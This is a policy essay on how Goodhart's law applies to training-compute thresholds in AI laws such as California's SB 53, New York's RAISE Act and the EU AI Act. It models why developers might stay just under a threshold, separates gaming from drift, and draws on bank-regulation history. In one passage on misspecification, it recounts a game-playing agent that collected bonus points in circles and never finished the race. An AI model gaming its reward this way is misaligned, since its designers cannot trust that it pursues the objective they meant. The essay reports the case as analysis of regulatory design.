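# Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of Compute, Cost and Energy Thresholds in AI Regulation

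## Regulatory proxies and Goodhart's law

Several laws on artificial intelligence apply only above a numerical threshold, most often the amount of computation used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. Suppose a developer that has never trained a model on that scale plans a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations. It becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts the run. It must then publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer can avoid all of these duties by cutting the planned run by 5 percent before training starts. Stopping a larger run early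 would not avoid them, because the act covers anyone who starts training and "intends to use" the stated amount.

A 5 percent difference in training compute would hardly change the resulting model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a defence of such rules from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that the compute used in training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, compute grows 5 percent in about two weeks.

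The count of operations is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of what lawmakers care about, here the risk of catastrophic harm. The threshold is 10^26, the value above which the duties apply. The act is a targeted control, a rule that lawmakers intend to bind only the few systems or developers they judge most dangerous. The California Legislature stated this aim in its findings, which describe tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A targeted control depends heavily on its threshold because a model below it is exempt from every duty. If developers can lower the count without reducing the danger, which this report calls gaming, the control may miss the models it was meant to cover.

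### Why rules use proxies at all

Instead of setting a numerical threshold, lawmakers could require every developer of a dangerous model to take reasonable care, and leave regulators and courts to decide which models are dangerous. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in 1991 why lawmakers often prefer a specific rule: "Speed Limit 55" is easier to follow, and to enforce consistently, than "drive safely". A driver can check their speed on the speedometer and a police officer can measure it with radar, but two officers might disagree about whether someone was driving safely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, applies Schauer's comparison to new technologies.

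The simpler rule also produces errors. A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that a perfectly drafted rule would leave alone, such as driving safely at 60, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that such a rule would cover, such as driving dangerously at 50. Many workable rules are both, and lawmakers accept the errors because a rule that everyone can apply is often more useful than a more precise rule that nobody can apply.

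Sometimes the errors are large. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that, read literally, this covers people who share a password with a partner or look at social media at work. Under-inclusion can have graver results. In a 1967 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in Earth orbit. The Soviet Union then turned to a system that sent missiles into an orbital path and brought them down before they completed a circuit. The system complied with the treaty because an object that has not completed a circuit is not in orbit, but it still allowed a strike that would evade the American early-warning network. The Soviets did not agree to a better-drafted ban until 1979.

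California's lawmakers acknowledged in their act's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation. By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the act's definitions. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The Legislature did not require the department to consider how easily a developer could stay just under the threshold, although outside verification would at least expose false figures.

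### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

A rule can be over- or under-inclusive even if nobody changes their behaviour because of it. The British economist Charles Goodhart addressed what happens when people do. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." An authority may find that something it can measure moves together with something it cares about, and start basing decisions on the measurement. But that relationship depends on how people behave, and the authority's decisions give them reasons to behave differently.

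The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from research on social programmes, in a 1976 paper published in a journal in 1979. Versions of his law go back to 1969, so he probably came before Goodhart. "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making," he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Goodhart's remark concerns the loss of a reliable relationship, to which Campbell adds damage to the activity itself. His example was school tests, which may be a fair indicator of achievement under ordinary teaching. When scores become the goal of teaching, they stop being a fair indicator and the teaching suffers too.

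The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on audits of British universities that a measure "ceases to be a good measure" when it becomes a target. She drew on Keith Hoskin, who had published a close variant the year before. Her version is broader than Goodhart's and also stronger, since he wrote only of a tendency. His weaker claim is safer to apply to regulation, because a speed limit can still slow traffic even if many drivers settle just below it.

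The regularity in AI is that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Much of the evidence for it comes from years when developers had no legal reason to limit the number of operations they used, and a threshold gives them one. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a firm planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 can avoid it by cutting the run by about 5%, while a firm planning 10^27 would have to cut nine-tenths. The pressure Goodhart described should therefore be greatest just above the threshold, although it would extend to much larger runs if developers found ways to lower the count without losing capability. Campbell's version raises the further concern that developers will come to choose training methods based on how the law counts their operations.

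### Training compute and the case for it

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, though rules and researchers differ on whether to include work done after the main training run. This total is easy to confuse with computing speed, which is measured in FLOP per second, because the 2023 US executive order set a threshold on the total for training runs and another on the speed of computing clusters.

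Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 of these chips would need about a year at full rated speed to reach 10^26 operations.

They use this count mainly because it tracks capability. Experiments have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for more purposes and because more people come to rely on them.

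A developer can also estimate a model's total training compute before training starts, using the model's design and the amount of data. It has commercial reasons to get the estimate right, since a leading model may need tens of thousands of chips. Because the estimate is available early, a regulator can ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. The company that supplies the chips can check the figure, because it can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's design or data.

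Compute also tracks the cost of training. Heim and Koessler estimate that the hardware for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. They assume that Nvidia's H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. A high threshold therefore spares small firms and university groups, at least until prices fall.

They also argue that compute is hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less of it ends up with a weaker and so less risky model, whereas it might lower a benchmark score without much changing what the model can do. They grant that better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires, but they class this as natural progress rather than circumvention. The argument is sound for a given architecture and training method, a condition they state themselves, but a developer looking for a way under the threshold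 would try to change the architecture or the method. Even if both stay the same, a developer that cuts its training compute by 5 percent gets a model only slightly weaker, and few users would notice the difference.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Training compute is only indirectly linked to harm. It correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Capabilities can appear to jump while loss falls smoothly, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Risk also depends on factors other than the model, including how many people want to misuse it and how well institutions cope with attacks. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

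Lawmakers can base a threshold on something more closely tied to the harm. A capability threshold applies when tests show that a model can do a specific task, such as give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. A risk threshold applies when the estimated likelihood and severity of harm exceed a set level. Both fit the purpose of the law better than a count of operations does, but capability and especially risk are much harder to measure.

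Heim and Koessler propose that stricter duties should depend on better measures. They would use compute as a first filter to select models for notification and testing, then use the test results to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. They cite a similar arrangement in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the systemic risks they create.

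Under California's act, a large developer that crosses 10^26 must describe its own thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct. But a developer that stays below the compute threshold, the crudest of these measures, never has to define a capability threshold or assess a risk under the act.

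### Thresholds in force and proposed

New York and Illinois have followed California. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and help pay for the office that oversees them. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

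The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses the same terms as California's law, including frontier developers and catastrophic risk. It also requires an independent audit, which no other state does, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The other duties summarized in *IL SB0315* (2026), from the bill-tracking service LegiScan, resemble those in California's law.

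Two thresholds are ten times lower, at 10^25. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above that figure is presumed to pose systemic risk, though researchers dispute whether the figure is right. Anthropic (2026) has proposed the same number for US federal law, combined with a test of company size, and is a developer that would itself be subject to the rule.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status, October 2026 | Source |
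|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | In force; these duties began to apply in August 2025 | Heim and Koessler |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Notify the government; report on security of the model; share results of adversarial testing | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Heim and Koessler |
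| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published risk framework and regular summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million revenue | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement from large developers | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | New York State Senate |
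| Illinois SB 315 | Applies to "frontier" and "large frontier" developers, the categories California uses | Risk framework; transparency and incident reports; annual independent audit | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028 | Skadden; LegiScan |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Safety framework; risk reports every six months; incident reports within 15 days; independent evaluation | Proposal of June 2026 | Anthropic |

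The heavier the duties above a threshold, the more a developer gains by staying below it. Most of these laws still impose modest duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that those that passed mostly mirror what the industry already does. A company that publishes a safety framework anyway gains little by staying under 10^26 in California, where the civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers.

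Illinois's audits will increase the regulatory burden on covered developers. Anthropic's proposal would increase it further, since its options include barring a developer from deploying more covered models until it corrects a violation. The company also expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that lawmakers may eventually want a threshold based on capabilities.

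## Four ways a proxy fails, and how gaming differs from drift

Training methods may improve until a dangerous model needs fewer than 10^26 operations, as Anthropic expects. A developer may also lower its count on purpose to escape the law. Either way, a dangerous model ends up below the threshold, and a regulator that sees only the count can't tell which happened. The difference matters because the two problems have different remedies.

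Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that people often treat as one. They imagine a regulator that cares about a goal, G, but cannot observe it, so it selects the cases where a metric, M, reaches some value c. For a compute threshold, M is the number of training operations, c is 10^26, and G is the danger a model poses, which the regulator wants to detect rather than increase. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse.

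### The four mechanisms

Regressional failure requires only random error in the measure. Suppose M = G + X, where M is the count, G is the danger and X is the error. A model with a very high count is probably more dangerous than most, but its error is probably high too, so we should expect it to be less dangerous than its count suggests. If danger and error are independent, follow bell curves and have the same variance, a model 2 points above average on the count is on average only 1 point above average in danger. The error might come from differences in efficiency. A wasteful developer might need 1.2 × 10^26 operations to build what a more skilful one builds with 8 × 10^25. The threshold then covers the wasteful developer and misses the skilful one, even if neither knows the threshold exists.

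Garrabrant first listed the mechanisms in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and called this one the most benign and the hardest to avoid. A regulator facing only random error should still inspect the models with the highest counts. A reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, argues that this isn't Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect before anyone used it and gets no worse with use. That seems right for a threshold, and lawyers already call the resulting errors over- and under-inclusion.

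El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of optimizing a measure depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. When very large gaps are common enough, pushing the measure to extremes can harm the goal rather than just fail to help it. If a few models had enormous counts but posed little danger, a regulator that concentrated on the highest counts might spend its time on those models.

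Extremal failure occurs when the proxy moves outside the range in which people learned its relationship to the goal. The curve they fitted may be too simple to hold at the extremes, or the relationship itself may change. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Both problems could arise with compute. Researchers have to extrapolate scaling laws from smaller training runs to larger ones, and Heim and Koessler accept that the main training run may come to matter less to a model's final capabilities. The relationship also differs between kinds of model. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general figure.

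With a threshold, however, nobody is trying to maximize the count. Developers who want to stay under the threshold look for models with unusually high capability for their count, and past data will contain few of those.

In causal failure, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, someone who uses a wind model to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. Suppose a government capped all training runs at 10^26 operations because larger runs had produced more dangerous models. Part of that correlation exists because rich developers buy more chips and also hire better researchers and collect better data. A cap would reduce the compute but not the quality of the researchers or data, so danger would fall by less than the correlation implied. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a test for causal failure, which is whether the problem disappears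 when the regulator only selects cases with a high proxy value and does nothing to change that value. A threshold that only selects models for testing avoids this failure, provided developers don't respond to it.

Adversarial failure occurs when a second agent, whose goals differ from the regulator's, responds to the metric. In the version Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, the regulator changes what the agent wants by attaching an incentive to the metric, and the agent then changes some factor that the regulator had ignored or assumed to be constant. The name comes from a perhaps apocryphal story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm them. A developer under a compute threshold wants to maximize its profit, which includes the cost of compliance if its training count exceeds 10^26 operations. The ignored factor could be the computation a model uses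 to answer each request, which is not included in the training count.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind Goodhart's original law. The critical reply describes the category as too broad to be very useful. Manheim partly agreed, but answered that failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. His answer fits thresholds well, because a developer that wants to escape one can exploit the noise, the untested extremes or the gap between correlation and cause, without needing a new kind of weakness in the proxy.

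### Targets and triggers

One objection to applying Goodhart's Law to compute thresholds is that Strathern's version concerns targets, and no government asks developers to hit 10^26. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of controls on the weaponization of AI, nevertheless applies the phrase about measures and targets directly to compute thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as "a simple decision rule" that compares a quantity with a value and subjects those above it to more scrutiny. On that description, the compute count is a trigger rather than a target. A school told to raise its test scores has a reason to work on them, but telling a developer that large models receive more scrutiny doesn't instruct it to build a model of any particular size.

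Some triggers don't distort the measure they use. Heim and Koessler note that the US Environmental Protection Agency begins its ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant has crossed a set level. At an abandoned site, nobody is left who would gain from lowering that number. A trigger creates pressure to game the measure only if someone controls the measure, knows where the threshold is, and would give something up to be on the other side of it.

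*Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives a clear example from tax law. The US Saver's Credit gave a married couple with an income of $30,000 a credit of 50 percent on up to $2,000 of retirement savings. At $30,001 the rate fell to 20 percent, so one more dollar of income could cost the couple $600. This gave couples near $30,000 a good reason to aim for that figure, though Congress did not want anyone to do so. Economists call such a jump a notch. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes it from a kink, where only the slope changes, as when a higher tax rate applies just to the income above a line.

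A compute threshold is a notch because a single operation past 10^26 triggers duties for the whole model. A fixed cost of compliance is enough to create a notch, even without a tax or fine, as Kanbur and Keen (2014) point out in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*. Providers gain by getting a model under the threshold whether or not they make it less dangerous. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), warned of this incentive in the EU's rule.

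So the objection fails as a general defence of triggers, although a trigger puts pressure on fewer developers than a target would.

How precisely a rule sets its limit may also affect gaming. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error and copied profitable rivals. Under an ambiguous rule, 36.7 percent of firms ended up in a narrow band just inside the legal limit. Under a precise, machine-readable rule, 41.1 percent did, and harm to consumers also rose. The direction of the result is unsurprising because the payoffs were set to make behaviour near the limit cheaper, and the paper presents its findings as a demonstration of a mechanism rather than an estimate of what real firms do. The findings may still be relevant to compute thresholds, because a count of operations is about as precise as a legal limit can be.

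### A model of the choice at the line

A simple calculation shows how far beyond the line the pressure extends. Let a training run of C operations be worth a ln C to the developer, which means that every doubling adds the same value. Let each operation cost p. Without a threshold, the developer chooses C to maximize

a ln C − pC.

One more operation adds a/C in value and costs p, so the developer prefers a size of C* = a/p. Its compute bill is then pC* = a.

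Now suppose that any run above a threshold T brings a fixed compliance cost K, and that the developer would prefer a run larger than T. If it trains at its preferred size, it gets a ln C* − a − K. If it stops at T, it gets a ln T − pT. Write r for C*/T, the preferred run as a multiple of the threshold, so that pT = a/r. Stopping at T is then better when

K/a > ln r − 1 + 1/r.

The right-hand side is what the developer loses by training a smaller model than it wanted, as a share of what it would have spent on compute for the larger one. The dollar figures below assume a threshold of 10^26 and use Heim and Koessler's estimate that a run of that size costs $70 million.

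| Preferred run, as a multiple of the threshold | Compliance cost that makes stopping worthwhile, as a share of the preferred compute bill | The same cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.12% | $86,000 |
| 1.16 | 1% | $850,000 |
| 1.62 | 10% | $11 million |
| 2 | 19% | $27 million |
| 10 | 140% | $980 million |

A developer planning 1.05 × 10^26 operations would cut its run to avoid compliance costs of less than $100,000, while one planning 10^27 would accept almost any duty legislators are likely to impose. Light duties therefore distort only a narrow range of runs. The range ends at about 1.16 times the threshold if compliance costs 1 percent of the compute bill, and at about 1.62 times if it costs 10 percent. A tenfold increase in compliance costs thus widens the range only about fourfold.

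Developers also move through the range as their preferred runs grow. At fourfold growth a year, the rate Heim and Koessler give for the field, a compliance cost of 1 percent would keep a developer at the threshold for less than six weeks, and a cost of 10 percent for about four months. A short delay in coverage is a smaller problem than permanent escape, although four months is long enough to release a model.

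This supports Heim and Koessler's case for tying stricter duties to better measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds on similar grounds for procedural duties, such as registering a model with the government. If the threshold fails, some companies do more paperwork than regulators intended. For rules that restrict how a company can deploy a model, the same paper recommends careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that regulators can adapt.

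The level of the threshold also matters, because a fixed cost is a larger share of the cost of a smaller run. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a duty costing $1 million would keep developers below a threshold of 10^26 if they had planned runs of up to about 1.17 times that size. With the threshold at 10^25, where a run costs about $7 million, the same duty would affect plans of up to about 1.58 times the threshold.

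These figures depend on the logarithm, but the basic result holds for any smooth value curve. At its preferred size, a developer gains almost nothing from the last few operations, so it loses very little by cutting them, and even a small regulatory duty can lead it to stay below the threshold. A developer in a close race may not have a smooth curve. If customers all choose the best model, falling slightly behind a rival could cost far more than compliance, and the developer would then exceed the threshold.

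In the model, a developer also pays K again for each run. In practice, much of the cost of a risk framework is per company rather than per AI system, so a developer that has already crossed the threshold saves less by keeping its next run below it. The pressure to stay below should be strongest on companies about to cross for the first time.

If every developer behaved as the model predicts, no run would fall just above the threshold. Kanbur and Keen describe the same "hole" among taxpayers. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024) note in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* that real data show fewer people above notches, but not none, because people face obstacles to adjusting and sometimes misunderstand the rule. AI developers plan large runs carefully and probably make fewer such mistakes than taxpayers. But they do few of these runs each year, so a gap would be hard to distinguish from chance.

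The most restrictive assumption is that the developer tells the truth and can respond only by training a smaller model. Kanbur and Keen allow for false declarations but likewise exclude splitting a business into parts "to keep things manageable". A developer trying to stay under the threshold would consider every option.

### Telling gaming from drift

Gaming means changing or misstating a proxy to escape a rule while keeping what the rule was aimed at. A developer that trims a training run by 5 percent to get under the threshold is gaming it, but one that gives up a planned run of 10^27 operations and settles for a much weaker model is not, since it has given up most of the capability that worried lawmakers. Drift occurs when technical change weakens the link between proxy and risk without anyone intending to escape the rule. Four hypothetical developers illustrate the difference. Each wants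 a model that until recently would have taken 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the threshold is 10^26.

Alder adopts a more efficient training method to save money and needs only 8 × 10^25 operations. Its model is as capable as models trained the old way, but the law doesn't cover it. This is drift, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Cheaper computation adds to it. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021.

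Drift can also make a rule cover too much. As computation gets cheaper, more developers train models that exceed a fixed threshold but are no longer near the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts that, by the end of 2028, 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations and 81 will exceed 10^26.

Birch splits its run between two companies. One trains the model for 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to the other, which continues for another 6 × 10^25. This is avoidance, which means arranging an activity so that a true figure falls below the threshold. Slemrod reports a similar case from Jerusalem, where the property tax per square metre rose by about a third for apartments of more than 120 square metres. Some buyers reportedly bought two smaller adjacent apartments and knocked down the wall between them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists moving functions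 across organizational boundaries among the ways firms reduce their formal exposure to a rule without reducing their real impact, and treats such moves as rational and normal. Birch's plan works only if the law counts each company's operations separately. If the law counts everything that went into the model, the second company has to report 1.2 × 10^26, and reporting half of that would be lying.

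Cedar trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and falsifies its logs to show 9 × 10^25. This is misreporting, which means giving a false figure for the proxy. The model and the training run are the same as they would have been without the law, and an inspector with the chip supplier's records could discover the discrepancy. Misreporting can easily pass for a real change in behaviour. Daniel Hungerman, an economist at Notre Dame, observes that studies of tax notches have often attributed much of the crowding below them to changes in the income people report rather than the income they earn.

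He's simulation separates the two by tracking both what firms do and what the enforcement system measures. When the rule became more precise, the measured share of firms in the band just inside the limit rose from 28.1 to 40.3 percent, nearly three times the rise in the share based on actual conduct. In the model, the gap came from a cleaner signal rather than lying, but in either case a cluster of reported counts at 9.9 × 10^25 would not show regulators how many developers had actually reduced their training compute.

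Dogwood stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and has the model use more computation on each request, which recovers much of the lost capability. This is redesign, which means changing the product itself so that it falls below the threshold but keeps most of its value. Carmakers have done the same. Slemrod recounts that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, carmakers soon offered a panel truck with windows and upholstered seats in the back.

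Redesign changes the result of the model above. Suppose a developer can restore all the capability it wants by uncounted means, at an extra cost of q. It will then stay under the threshold whenever q is less than K, however large a run it originally planned. Gaming is no longer limited to runs planned just above the threshold, and depends instead on how good and how cheap the substitute is. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that computation in use can replace training compute only within limits, and that doing so may not pay because it makes every request more expensive. That would discourage a company with millions of users, but it is less reassuring about danger, since a malicious user might need only a few requests.

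Alder and Dogwood are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both report true figures and end up with capable models that the law doesn't cover. If Alder had chosen its method because of the threshold, the same run would count as redesign. Dogwood might also have an innocent explanation, since developers can have other reasons to use more computation when running a model, and OpenAI's o1 model already relied on this technique. The distinction depends on what each company would have done without the law. Outsiders can rarely observe that, and a company that had several reasons for its choice may not know either.

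### The broader idea of misspecification

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* defines governance misspecification without reference to motive, as what occurs when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics. The name comes from AI safety research, where a system may pursue the objective its designers wrote down instead of the one they had in mind. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI agent for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses without finishing the race.

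The concept covers bad drafting, exploitation and obsolescence. In 2011 Nevada's legislature defined autonomous vehicles so broadly that the definition included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and it had to repeal the law and start again. The Soviet Union used near-orbital missiles to exploit a gap in a treaty. Computers improved so quickly that US export limits on supercomputers kept becoming obsolete, and the Clinton administration raised them six times between 1994 and 2000.

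Some cases fit more than one description. In 1992 Congress required royalties on digital recording equipment but excluded recordings held on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early mp3 player that copied files from a computer, the court held that the device fell outside the act. It acknowledged that any manufacturer could now escape the act by passing music through a hard drive. The drafters had expected digital tape to prevail, the technology had changed, and manufacturers had a loophole to exploit. A legislature could decide whether to repair the act without knowing which of these did the most damage.

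For that purpose the broad concept works well, since a threshold that misses dangerous models needs attention whether the cause is Alder's drift or Dogwood's gaming. It is less helpful for choosing a remedy. The article recommends frequent review, rapid updating and clear statements of purpose. Updating suits drift, because a developer like Alder isn't tracking the threshold and won't change its behavior when the threshold moves. Dogwood is tracking it and can adjust. In He's simulation, regulators who adjusted the limit and the rate of audits in response to harm and crowding reduced harm to consumers slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194 on the model's scale. The share of firms just inside the limit barely changed, at 40.9 percent compared with 41.1 percent under a fixed rule.

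## Gaming of thresholds in financial regulation

The firms in He's study were simulated. Real banks offer a better test because regulators have set numerical limits for them for half a century and recorded how the banks responded. These records also help distinguish gaming from drift. A bank that changes a figure to escape a rule will often change it back once the rule lapses or the reporting date passes, but technical progress does not reverse at those times.

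### The corset on British bank deposits

When Goodhart made his remark in 1975, he was working at the Bank of England, which was struggling to control the growth of money and credit. In 1973 bank lending to the private sector grew by 33 percent, and M3, a broad measure of money that includes bank deposits, grew by 28 percent. Banks financed this lending by bidding for large deposits in the wholesale markets. In December 1973 the Bank announced a scheme, known as the corset, to make such growth expensive. It operated in three periods before the authorities abolished it in June 1980. *The supplementary special deposits scheme* (Bank of England, 1982) reviews the results.

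The proxy was the growth of a bank's interest-bearing sterling deposits. Each bank could increase these deposits up to a set rate, such as 1 percent a month for most of the third period. If they grew faster, the bank had to place part of the excess with the Bank of England at no interest. Under the scale in use from November 1974, it had to place 5 percent of the first 3 percentage points of excess growth, 25 percent of the next 2 points and 50 percent of anything beyond. At the top rate, a bank that took in another £100 could lend only £50 of it. The penalty applied only to the excess, so the corset created a series of kinks rather than a notch, but banks and their customers still found it worth avoiding.

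The best-measured way around the corset was the bank bill. A company that wanted to borrow £1 million issued a bill, a promise to pay that sum later, and its bank guaranteed payment. The company then raised the money by selling the bill to an investor outside the banking system, who might otherwise have put the cash on deposit. The investor got an asset about as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit, and the bank still bore the risk of default. But the bank had taken no deposit, so the transaction did not count under the corset.

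| Corset period | Bank bills held outside the banks beforehand | At the end or peak | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1973 to February 1975 | £350 million | £500 million | £320 million (late 1976) |
| November 1976 to August 1977 | £320 million | £430 million | £150 million (early 1978) |
| June 1978 to June 1980 | £150 million | Nearly £2,700 million | Less than £500 million |

Strong demand for credit probably explains some of the eighteenfold rise in the third period. But the total fell by more than four-fifths after the corset ended, which suggests most of the rise was gaming.

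Banks also lent money to discount houses, which dealt in short-term bills and were exempt from the scheme. A bank could subtract some of this lending from its deposit count, and the houses used the money to buy bills from the bank, moving loans to companies off its books. Small banks were exempt too, and in the third period they grew disproportionately fast. Some banks may have persuaded customers to borrow elsewhere over the monthly date when banks drew up their figures. Many bankers also saw the second and third periods coming, and banks appear to have built up their deposits in advance to start from a higher base.

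The deposits that the corset counted diverged from the money supply that the authorities wanted to control. From 1976 the government set targets for a version of M3 that counted only sterling. This measure generally grew faster than the counted deposits when the corset was on, and the gap tended to close when it was off. That pattern closely fits Goodhart's remark, although he wrote it when only the first period of the corset had ended, and most of the evidence came later.

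The Bank of England responded to some of these methods. For the third period, announced in June 1978, it calculated each bank's allowance from average deposits over the six months to April, so a last-minute increase would not help. It left bank bills out of the count. Its review argued that including them would have driven borrowing into channels that were harder to measure, such as direct loans between companies. Instead, it published figures for the bills, which let analysts add them back to the money supply. After the government abolished exchange controls in October 1979, depositors could use foreign banks that the corset did not cover. The Governor asked UK banks not to evade the scheme by booking business offshore, but he could not bind foreign banks.

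The Bank concluded that the corset had largely contained the growth of wholesale deposits and had stopped borrowers from profiting by drawing on overdrafts and redepositing the money at higher rates. This conclusion calls for some caution because the Bank was judging its own policy and each announcement of the corset came with other measures, such as higher interest rates or spending cuts. But a temporary limit can plausibly work because, according to the review, parallel markets take time and money to set up.

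### Capital rules and conduits

Banks later used guarantees in much the same way under the capital rules of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses first. The rules require banks to have capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, a total in which the value of each asset is multiplied by a fixed weight for its class. Mortgage securities guaranteed by the US agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a weight of 20 percent, and euro-area government bonds had a weight of zero, even as some of those governments ran into credit problems in 2009 and 2010. Because all assets in a class have the same weight, the rules give a bank no reason to prefer the safer ones, and the riskier ones usually pay more.

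Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied a much more elaborate response in *Securitization without risk transfer*. A conduit is a company that a bank sets up to hold assets such as mortgages, typically for three to five years. The conduit pays for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that mostly falls due within 30 days, and sells new paper to repay the old. Investors bought the paper because the bank guaranteed it.

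The capital requirement depended on the type of guarantee. A credit guarantee obliged the bank to repay investors whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital for it as if the bank had held the assets itself. A liquidity guarantee obliged the bank to pay only if the assets weren't in default, and before 2004 US regulators required no capital for it. Banks made liquidity guarantees almost identical to credit guarantees by defining default by a measure that changes slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. Paper that matured in days or weeks would almost always fall due before the assets met that definition, so investors could decline to renew it and be repaid.

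Suppose a bank had to hold $8 of capital for every $100 of loans. If it moved the loans to a conduit and provided a credit guarantee, it still needed $8. If it provided a liquidity guarantee instead, it needed no capital before 2004, and 80 cents after US regulators set the requirement at a tenth of the full rate.

Conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding by July 2007, twice as much as in January 2004. Commercial banks faced the strictest capital rules, and their conduits' paper with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion. Mortgage lenders and structured finance companies showed no such increase. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Two countries are a small sample, but the contrast suggests that banks used conduits mainly to lower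 their capital requirements.

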